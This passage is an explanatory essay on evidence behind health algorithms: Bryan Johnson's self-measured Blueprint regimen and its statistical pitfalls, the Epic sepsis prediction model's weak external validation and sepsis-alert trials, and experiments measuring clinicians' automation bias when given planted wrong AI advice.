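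People seem to make most of the decisions in Blueprint, although the word "algorithm" suggests software. In 2023 a team of 30 doctors carried out Johnson's scans and experiments, according to Fortune (2023). When he stopped taking a drug the following year, he wrote that "we" had suspected it and "we" had decided to stop. Mills (2026), in *This "Don't Die" guy has his limits for AI*, quotes him as saying that he would never trust his health to an AI, because current systems still make stupid mistakes. He does use AI tools to make sense of the 4.2 billion data points he says he has collected in five years, more than any person could master. Johnson and his doctors therefore use AI as decision support, but they write the rules that Johnson must then follow for the rest of the day. Not every choice is based on the data, since Vice noted that he stays mostly vegan out of personal preference.

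### The case for not choosing

Johnson told an audience that at about 7 p.m. a version of himself he calls "Evening Bryan" would turn up and eat a whole pan of brownies. He eventually "fired" Evening Bryan, which Fortune (2023) called simpler and more effective than some of his exotic treatments. He made the point more generally to Vice, saying that people let their minds do whatever they want, while the heart and liver have no say. So he measures his organs and bases his rules on the measurements. His argument doesn't depend on organs having wishes. A rested person with test results can choose better than the same person tired and hungry twelve hours later, but the morning's choice only matters if the person can't reverse it that evening.

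Economists call this precommitment, and some good experiments support it. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account in which they deposited their own money for six months and lost it if they then failed a urine test for nicotine. Only 11% signed up, but everyone offered the account, taken as a group, passed the test 3 percentage points more often than a control group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at 12 months. Planning alone also helps. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests of "if-then" plans, in which people decide in advance when and where they will act, and found that the plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people reached their goals.

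In the smoking experiment, though, everyone already knew the rule was good. The same is true of much of Blueprint. Johnson recommends sleep, a healthy diet and exercise before anything else, and a fixed routine is a sensible way to get them. But precommitment makes a person follow a bad rule as faithfully as a good one, so it doesn't help with his experimental drugs, where the difficulty is knowing what to take.

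### Blood markers and ageing clocks

Johnson judges his rules almost entirely by surrogate endpoints, which can mislead even when the biology looks convincing. In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that predicted sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. According to its 1991 report, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebo.

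One of Johnson's own experiments shows a milder version of the problem. He had a gene therapy intended to raise follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. His follistatin level rose by 160%, but Fortune (2023) reported that he had not yet set any new personal records in his workouts. The blood test showed that the therapy had produced the protein, but not whether the protein had helped him.

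His best-known claims involve epigenetic ageing clocks. The pattern of methyl groups, small chemical tags attached to DNA, changes with age. A clock is a formula, usually fitted by machine learning, that estimates age or rate of ageing from the tags at selected sites. Farnam Street, introducing an interview with Johnson, credits him with slowing his ageing by the equivalent of 31 years. According to Vesti.bg's *Биохакерът Брайън Джонсън*, he told the *Telegraph* in October 2026 that his doctors put his biological age at 18, though he accepted that his cells are getting older.

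First-generation clocks were trained to predict calendar age, and second-generation clocks to predict illness and death. Lifespan Research Institute quotes Steve Horvath, who pioneered the clocks, as calling the fall in Johnson's first-generation readings "very impressive". Horvath added that those clocks predict disease and death less well than the second generation. He offered, through Vice, to reanalyse the data, but Johnson's team reportedly declined.

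A single reading can also be badly wrong. *A computational solution for bolstering reliability of epigenetic clocks* (Higgins-Chen et al., 2022) reports that, for six prominent clocks, two tests of the same sample could differ by up to nine years. Corrected versions of the clocks brought most pairs of results to within a year and a half of each other. With errors as large as those of the original clocks, someone who tests repeatedly can easily get a favorable result by chance. If repeat tests scatter with a standard deviation of three years, the lowest of ten results will on average be about 4.6 years too low.

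Different clocks can also give different results for the same treatment. In CALERIE, a two-year randomised trial of eating fewer calories, Waziry and colleagues (2023) found that the diet slightly slowed ageing as measured by a clock called DunedinPACE but made no significant difference on two others, PhenoAge and GrimAge. Nobody has yet shown that lowering a clock reading makes a person live longer.

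### How one person's results mislead

Suppose a healthy man's readings for a marker of inflammation average 90 and vary by about 10 points either side. After a reading of 105, his doctors add a supplement. The next reading will probably be closer to 90 even if the supplement does nothing, because the 105 was mostly chance. This effect, called regression to the mean, will occur repeatedly in a regimen that responds to every bad reading, and it will make unnecessary supplements seem to have worked.

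Johnson also changes many things at once. Suppose he changes his diet, his bedtime and two of his pills in the same month, and his cholesterol falls. More tests, or more precise ones, can make him surer that it fell, but they can't show how much each change contributed.

Measuring more markers also produces more false findings. If Johnson tests 100 independent markers before and after a change that does nothing, and counts a result as real when chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, he should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false findings. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Real markers tend to move together, which lowers the chance of at least one false finding but leaves the average at five.

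Suppose the change affects 10 of the markers and the tests detect 8 of them. The other 90 will produce 4.5 false findings on average, so more than a third of the apparent effects will be false. A much stricter threshold for each marker would remove most of these false findings, but the tests would also miss small effects that are real. Setting that threshold requires counting the comparisons, which is hard when software is searching billions of data points for anything interesting.

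### Two treatments he gave up

Rapamycin suppresses the immune system, and doctors mainly use it to stop the body rejecting a transplanted organ. It also lengthens the lives of mice, by 23% to 60% in studies that Scientific American's *Silicon Valley's longevity biohackers are engaged in a dangerous experiment* cites. Johnson started taking it in 2019 and tried several doses and schedules. He stopped in September 2024, citing skin infections, high glucose, abnormal blood fats and a raised resting heart rate. He had found no other cause for these problems, and changing the dose had not helped.

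Johnson was probably right about the drug, since infections and raised glucose and blood fats are familiar side effects in transplant patients. But that knowledge came from other people's trials and treatment, and he needed about five years of his own data to be convinced. According to FoundMyFitness, a health-science site, long-term use may also accelerate markers of ageing. That claim deserves as much caution as Johnson's favourable results from ageing clocks.

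In a shorter experiment, Johnson received a litre of plasma (the liquid part of blood) once a month for six months, including one litre from his teenage son, according to Al Jazeera's *براين جونسون.. الرجل الذي يطارد الخلود بمليوني دولار سنويا*. He stopped because he saw no benefit. Fortune (2023) reported that he defended the exchange on stage in July 2023, after admitting that it had brought no apparent gain. Scientific American still described the infusions as a regular part of his regimen in June 2026, but Johnson's statements contradict this.

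*Inside Bryan Johnson's quest to make 300 the new 70* (Mills, 2026) reports that Johnson maintains plasma helped his father. He attributes the difference between their results to his own markers, which he says already resemble an 18-year-old's. That is possible, but regression to the mean can also produce an improvement in one older man's before-and-after readings. The FDA has warned that infusions of young plasma have no proven benefit and carry risks.

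Johnson deserves some credit for announcing these failures, which supplement sellers rarely do. When Mills suggested that his own posts might be among the snake oil on social media, Johnson agreed and said, "Most things don't work."

### A disease behind a familiar number

On 30 June 2026 Johnson announced that he had autoimmune gastritis, in which the immune system attacks the stomach lining. Doctors had diagnosed it in May, according to AsiaOne's *Biohacker who wants to live forever reveals he has autoimmune disease* (2026). The disease has no cure, often causes no symptoms at first, and raises the risk of stomach cancer.

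The clue was a chronic shortage of iron. Business Today's *Can 'longevity' expert Bryan Johnson's $2 million experiment prevent disease?* says Johnson's iron stores had stayed low despite years of diet changes and supplements. Landymore (2026), in *Bryan Johnson Spent Tens of Millions Trying Not to Die*, says a colonoscopy that Johnson called "overdue" ruled out bleeding and cancer, and an endoscopy and biopsies then found the cause. RMF24's *„Mój żołądek sam siebie zjada”. Miliarder, który chce żyć wiecznie, usłyszał diagnozę* adds that the diagnosis came only after a change of medical team.

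If those accounts are right, the measurements had detected the problem, but for years the regimen aimed only to correct the low iron reading. Johnson eats almost no animal products, so his diet was an obvious explanation, and it took a doctor to question it. Still, the disease was at an early stage, and someone with ordinary care might have waited longer for a diagnosis.

Critics suggested that Johnson's treatments had caused the disease. He denies it, saying that doctors diagnosed him with an underactive thyroid at 21 and that thyroid and stomach autoimmunity are closely related (Primera Hora, *Biohacker que intenta vivir por 150 años*). That association is real, but it doesn't show when the gastritis began. *Bryan Johnson's Rx for immortality* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that he told Axios he is trying to "carbon date" his autoimmune conditions. He and his critics would have difficulty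 settling the question from his records because so many treatments have overlapped since 2019.

### A sound trial on one person

Johnson and his science team told *Nature*, in an article that Scientific American republished, that "we regard n-of-1 measurement as the next frontier", meaning detailed measurement of a single person. Nir Barzilai, a geneticist who studies ageing, said of this kind of work that "Science is not on n = 1". He overstates the point, because medicine has a respectable method for experimenting on one person, though it requires more than measurement.

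Rapamycin would have been a good candidate for a blinded trial on Johnson alone. A pharmacist would fill identical capsules with either the drug or an inactive powder. Johnson would take one kind for four weeks, stop for two weeks, then take the other kind for four weeks, with a coin toss deciding the order. Rapamycin has a half-life of about 60 hours, so only about 2% of the last dose would remain after the break. Neither he nor his doctors would know which capsules he was taking, so their hopes couldn't affect his behaviour or their reading of the results. He would write down a single outcome beforehand, such as resting heart rate, and change nothing else in his regimen during the trial.

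He then repeats the pair of periods six times, with a new coin toss for each pair. If the drug has no effect, his heart rate is equally likely to be higher in either period of a pair, so the chance that it is higher on rapamycin in all six pairs is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. The trial takes 70 weeks, and Johnson was on rapamycin long enough to have run it three times.

A group at Imperial College London did something similar in a trial called SAMSON (2020), with 60 people who had stopped taking statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, because of side effects. Each was due to spend four months on a statin, four on a placebo and four on no tablets, in random order, and recorded symptoms daily on a phone. On a scale from 0 to 100, symptoms averaged 8.0 with no tablets, 16.3 with the statin and 15.4 with the placebo. The symptoms were real, but most of the increase on the statin came from taking a tablet,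 not from the drug in it. The patients could not have learned this from tracking their symptoms if they had known which tablets they were taking.

Such trials suit effects that appear within weeks and fade when treatment stops. They cannot show whether a drug prevents cancer in Johnson, and they are of little use for a gene therapy, which he cannot stop and restart every month. Testing effects on lifespan requires large groups. Andrew Steele, a longevity researcher, estimated for *Nature* that an adequate trial of rapamycin in healthy adults would cost $50 million to $100 million. Johnson dismissed the suggestion that he should fund trials, telling Axios that the findings would be "insignificant in the grand scheme of things".

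Smaller trials are planned or under way. *A Pilot Randomized Controlled Study of Combinatorial Gerotherapeutics for Healthspan Improvement* (2025) is a protocol for testing rapamycin, metformin and several other products by telemedicine in people aged 60 to 80. Its target outcomes are also biomarkers, so randomisation would make the results more trustworthy than Johnson's but would not show that anyone lives longer.

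### Blueprint's customers

Other people now follow versions of the regimen. Johnson's company sells supplements and food under the Blueprint name, and another of his businesses, Immortals, charges between $75,000 and $1 million a year for personal care. Faye Mythen, who runs a longevity clinic in London, told *Nature* that clients ask for "the Blueprint" before anyone has measured any of their biomarkers. The one good reason for Johnson's regimen is that his doctors keep checking it against his own measurements, which doesn't apply to people who haven't been measured.

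The New York Times' *How Blueprint Founder Bryan Johnson Sought Control Via Confidentiality Agreements* (March 2025) drew on interviews with 30 people close to Johnson and his start-ups. Blueprint has tested its "Blueprint Stack" of supplements and meals on a larger group of some 1,700 people. Internal documents showed that about 60% of them had at least one side effect, according to The Week's *Inside the bizarre world of anti-ageing millionaire Bryan Johnson* (2025). In some participants, testosterone fell sharply or blood sugar rose into the prediabetic range. Many users said the supplements made them feel sick, according to Gizmodo's *Test Subjects for Bryan Johnson’s Anti-Aging Program*.

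Johnson accused the newspaper of knowingly publishing false and misleading statements, and said that testosterone had shown no statistically significant change. His reply and the newspaper's report could both be accurate. An average can hold steady while some people's levels fall sharply, and a few of 1,700 people would develop prediabetes over a few months without taking anything. The 60% figure is also hard to interpret alone, since patients in SAMSON reported many symptoms on an inactive tablet. Results from a comparison group would help distinguish these explanations.

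There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. J. Paul Neeley, a designer who took part, wrote about it in *When I'm 125?* (2025). A summary by Longreads (2025) lists late or faulty deliveries, problems with blood tests and confusion among participants about what to do. Participants who were unsure of the protocol may not have followed it, in which case the results would show little about the regimen. The confidentiality agreements are also a concern. Many of the newspaper's sources would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation from Johnson, and staff with that fear are less likely to report a safety problem in public.

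### A nutrition app in a randomised trial

ZOE, a British company, sells a personal nutrition programme that, like Blueprint, uses measurements of a person's body to guide what they eat. *Effects of a personalized nutrition program on cardiometabolic health* (Bermingham and colleagues, 2024) reports the company's randomised trial of the programme, the ZOE METHOD study. The 347 American participants were aged 41 to 70. For 18 weeks, 177 used an app that scored foods according to their glucose and blood-fat responses to meals, their gut bacteria and their health history. The other 170 received standard US dietary advice through a leaflet, video lessons and check-ins.

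The researchers had named two main outcomes in advance, LDL cholesterol and triglycerides (a type of blood fat). Triglycerides fell by 0.13 mmol/L more in the app group (P = 0.016), which passes the cautious threshold of 2.5% for each of two main outcomes. LDL cholesterol did not differ significantly. The app group also lost more weight and had lower HbA1c, but blood pressure, insulin and glucose did not differ. If the company had chosen which marker to report after seeing the results, it might have left out the cholesterol result.

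The trial supports ZOE's programme as a whole but does not show that personal measurements improved the advice. Participants knew which programme they were on, and an app that scores every meal gives more encouragement than a leaflet. A fairer test of personalisation would give both groups the same app but base one group's scores on other people's measurements. ZOE also had a commercial interest in the result, and the trial measured surrogate outcomes over four months. The trial is still better evidence of what a new user can expect from the programme than all of Johnson's data are for Blueprint.

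### When tracking backfires

Johnson finds constant measurement freeing, and nothing public suggests that it has harmed him. For other people, the experimental evidence is mixed. Jakicic and colleagues (2016) randomised 471 young adults in a two-year weight-loss programme. After six months, one group started recording diet and exercise on a website, while the other received a wearable activity monitor with its own web interface. By the end of the trial, the website group had lost an average of 5.9 kg and the wearable group 3.5 kg. The researchers could not explain the difference, and the devices were cruder than today's.

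Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave 63 people with insomnia invented feedback about their sleep, supposedly from a wrist monitor. Those told they had slept badly reported lower mood and more sleepiness during the day than those told they had slept well. If someone's regimen depends partly on how alert they feel, a faulty sleep score could therefore cause symptoms that seem to confirm it.

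## The Epic sepsis alert: a hospital algorithm that did worse when outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Treatment works best early, but the early signs, such as a fast pulse and fever, are also common in hospital patients without sepsis.

An insulin pump can rely on a glucose sensor, but no single reading shows that a patient has sepsis. Doctors diagnose it from vital signs, blood tests and their own suspicion of an infection, and they are often sure only in hindsight. Hospitals therefore have good reason to want software that checks every patient's record around the clock. The same uncertainty makes the software hard to test, because researchers must first decide which patients had sepsis.

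### From record to alert

Epic Systems sells electronic health records to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each item it takes from the record (age, existing illnesses, vital signs, test results, drugs and procedures) by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the total, *z*, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For example, a total of −3 gives about 5%, and −2 gives about 12%.

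Epic chose the weights by fitting the model to 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The fitting method penalised large weights so the model would rely less on coincidences in the data. Every hospital then used the same weights. When a patient's score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, the software alerts a nurse or doctor.

A hospital that already kept its records in Epic could add the model without bringing in another company's software, and hundreds did. In June 2021, Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) quoted a Wired article as saying that the model had still not been independently tested.

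### The test at Michigan

That month, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* how the model performed on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnostic code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this definition, 2,552 stays (6.6%) involved sepsis.

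Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan it was 0.63; random guessing would score 0.50. The researchers also counted alerts at a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model therefore had a sensitivity of 33% (843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases) and a specificity of 83% (29,775 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis). It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

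Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning each hospital needs to do. Epic said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, while ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one. This is a fair point about the false alarms, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 1,709 cases, and the AUROC of 0.63 already accounts for every possible threshold.

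Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis, triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly. To find them, staff would have had to check patients in 6,971 hospital stays, or 38 stays for each patient found. That might be worthwhile if a check takes two minutes, but probably not if it requires a blood test and a call to a doctor.

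### What an alert was worth

A doctor who sees an alert needs to know the chance that this patient has sepsis, which is the alert's positive predictive value. Bayes' rule gives it from the sensitivity, the specificity and the share of stays with sepsis:

(0.33 × 0.066) ÷ (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) = 0.0218 ÷ 0.1806 = 12%

The first term is the share of all stays that have both sepsis and an alert. The second term in the denominator is the share that have an alert but no sepsis, and it is about seven times larger because so few patients have sepsis. Even if the model had caught every case, its predictive value would have been only 29% at the same false alarm rate. Raising the specificity to 95% would have improved the predictive value slightly more, to 32%, without catching any more cases.

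If only 12% of alerts are correct, a nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right 88% of the time. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong begin to respond to all alerts, including true ones, more slowly or not at all, which is called alert fatigue. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, though it attributes this partly to workload.

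Trials can easily miss this effect. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how users change as they gain experience with the algorithm. In a trial lasting a few weeks, staff might respond quickly to alerts that they would ignore a year later.

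A doctor who relies on the software may also make an omission error by taking the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine. At Michigan, patients without an alert still had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, barely below the 6.6% average. The model's negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who had no sepsis, was 95%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Assuming that no patient ever had sepsis would have been right almost as often, 93% of the time.

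### Why the model did worse

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from what each counted as a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. Epic had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh considered this definition of little use to a hospital, which most needs help with patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

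The first version also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis at noon and ordered them, the patient's score could jump at 12:15. A test that counted that score would credit the model with predicting sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such late scores. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when Kamran's team used only scores from before treatment began. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives similar figures, with accuracy at 87% at first, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. Any model would lose some accuracy on earlier data, since early records contain fewer signs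 of disease. But an AUROC of 0.47 means that the scores were no better than random guesses before treatment, when a warning would have helped most.

Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Very sick patients often have abnormal vital signs and blood tests whether or not they have sepsis, which makes it harder for the model to identify those who do.

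Finally, a model's accuracy can change over time at a single hospital, which is called performance drift. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes how the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in ways that sepsis software developers had not anticipated. COVID-19 can cause fever, rapid breathing and organ damage, and Epic had fitted its model's fixed weights to patients from before the virus existed.

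### TREWS and the prompt clinician

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, has produced more encouraging results. In a study published in *Nature Medicine*, Adams and colleagues (2022) evaluated it over two years at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1).

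All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared prompt responses with slow or absent ones and could not show how the patients would have done without TREWS. It also did not assign the responses at random. A clinician who confirms an alert quickly may work on a quieter ward, or may be looking at a patient whose sepsis is obvious and easier to treat. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how sick the patients were, but records don't capture everything a doctor at the bedside can see.

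The commentary credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it. Their input may well have made a difference, since the result depends on clinicians opening alerts promptly. But the commentary acknowledges that TREWS also differs from Epic's model in its training data, its definition of sepsis and the support it had from its hospitals.

### Epic's second version

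Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and Epic lets each health system train it on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems: Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. At each system, they set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

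| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower predictive value than OHSU, because sepsis was less than a third as common there. A threshold that worked at Emory would have missed many more cases at Michigan. The new model also has no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out 10% to 30%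 of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

Letting clinicians see an alert can also distort a test of its accuracy. The researchers counted an infection as suspected when a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If a false alert prompted a doctor to do both, the patient could be recorded as a true case. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the new model went live, which suggests this was uncommon.

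Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. Its AUROC was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis they had trained it to predict, in line with the live results, and 0.94 and 0.85 on two other standard definitions. The number of sepsis cases among the same patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition, so an accuracy figure means little unless the definition is stated.

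The 0.89 also makes the model look better than it is. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and those patients are fairly easy to tell from people with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The overall figure stayed high when the researchers used only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, a clear improvement on the first version. It fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, another early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

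At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all encounters. Of those flagged, 11% had sepsis. At Michigan, the first version had flagged a similar share of patients, and a similar share of those flagged had sepsis, but it had caught only 33% of cases. The definitions and patients differed, but Epic seems to have reduced missed cases more than false alarms. Dutta and colleagues saw no drift, though they followed the model for less than six months.

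### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

Trials have given mixed results. The largest recent one, SCREEN (2025), covered 60,055 ward admissions at five Saudi hospitals and tested a simple rule instead of a learned model. The alert appeared when a patient had two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. Wards began with the alert running silently and switched to visible alerts in random order, a design known as a stepped wedge.

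According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% without. A benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for time period and differences between wards, when the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Some adjustment was necessary because wards switched to visible alerts later in the trial, during the pandemic, when 11.8% of patients arrived with COVID-19, compared with 5.2% before the switch. But the result depends on whether the statistical model correctly estimated the pandemic's effect on deaths.

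In SCREEN, nurses and doctors each acknowledged alerts for more than 70% of the patients who triggered them. Some of the extra treatment may have done harm. When staff could see the alerts, more patients began dialysis or similar kidney treatment (4.5% versus 3.6%), and slightly more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on.

Another stepped-wedge trial, by Scott and colleagues, tested an alert for septic shock that used two machine learning models. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, reports that about 39% of patients received early treatment whether or not clinicians could see the alert. Time to antibiotics did not materially change either.

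Two other trials found faster treatment, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. In an emergency department trial of 598 patients with sepsis, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days, compared with 22.5). At a Thai hospital where treatment was already quick, the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Notifying a pharmacist may explain part of the difference, since an alert sent to a specific person with a specific job is harder to ignore.

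Evidence from studies other than trials is more favourable but easier to doubt. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) examined the records of 718,000 NHS patients and found that deaths fell after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening tools. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the fall was significant in two of the three groups. A before-and-after study of Epic's first version by Cull and colleagues (2023) found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. Dutta and colleagues caution that this study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alert led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would fall even if the alert prevented no deaths.

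Neither validation of Epic's second version measured whether it reduces deaths. By August 2025, by Epic's own count, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it for live predictions. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

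## Experiments that give doctors wrong advice

If a sepsis alert doesn't go off and the doctor also misses the sepsis, the patient's record cannot show whether the doctor would have caught it without the software. Researchers therefore study the effect of wrong advice by planting errors. They choose cases with known answers, make the software's advice wrong in some of them, and give it to doctors without saying which cases they changed. Then they compare the decisions doctors make with wrong advice to those they make with correct advice or no advice.

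Those two comparisons measure different things. Suppose a doctor gets 80% of cases right with good advice, 65% alone and 50% with bad advice. Of the 30-point gap between good and bad advice, 15 points come from the good advice helping and 15 from the bad advice doing harm. Researchers also have to separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with trainee doctors, an answer counted as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion.

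### Mammograms with the wrong category

In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

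| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored almost the same, so a hospital that audited only those cases would see little difference between beginners and veterans. The experiment did not include readings without suggestions, so part of each group's drop in score with wrong suggestions reflects the help that right ones gave. Still, even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions.

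A smaller study did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which were false alarms. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers gave the "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

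Experience does not always protect doctors from wrong advice. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the least skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most skilled. Skilled readers start with more correct answers that the software can turn into errors, and prompts tuned to an average reader may help them little.

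### Trained physicians with a chatbot

Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggestion on every image, but physicians in a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 could choose whether to look at them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual references. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

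Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%; the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

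These averages cover all six vignettes, although only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the loss among those who consulted it was closer to 40 points. Both estimates are rough, because a physician who caught one error may have started to distrust the good advice too.

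Physicians in the trial often failed to reject ChatGPT's mistakes, even though they had studied the technology's weaknesses and were free to ignore its advice. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show that flawed advice was worse than no advice.

### Labels that the outcomes contradicted

In the Pakistan trial, physicians never learned what happened to the patients. In ordinary practice, doctors see results, so they might be expected to notice when the software's advice is repeatedly wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether they do in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians.

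Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either group in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

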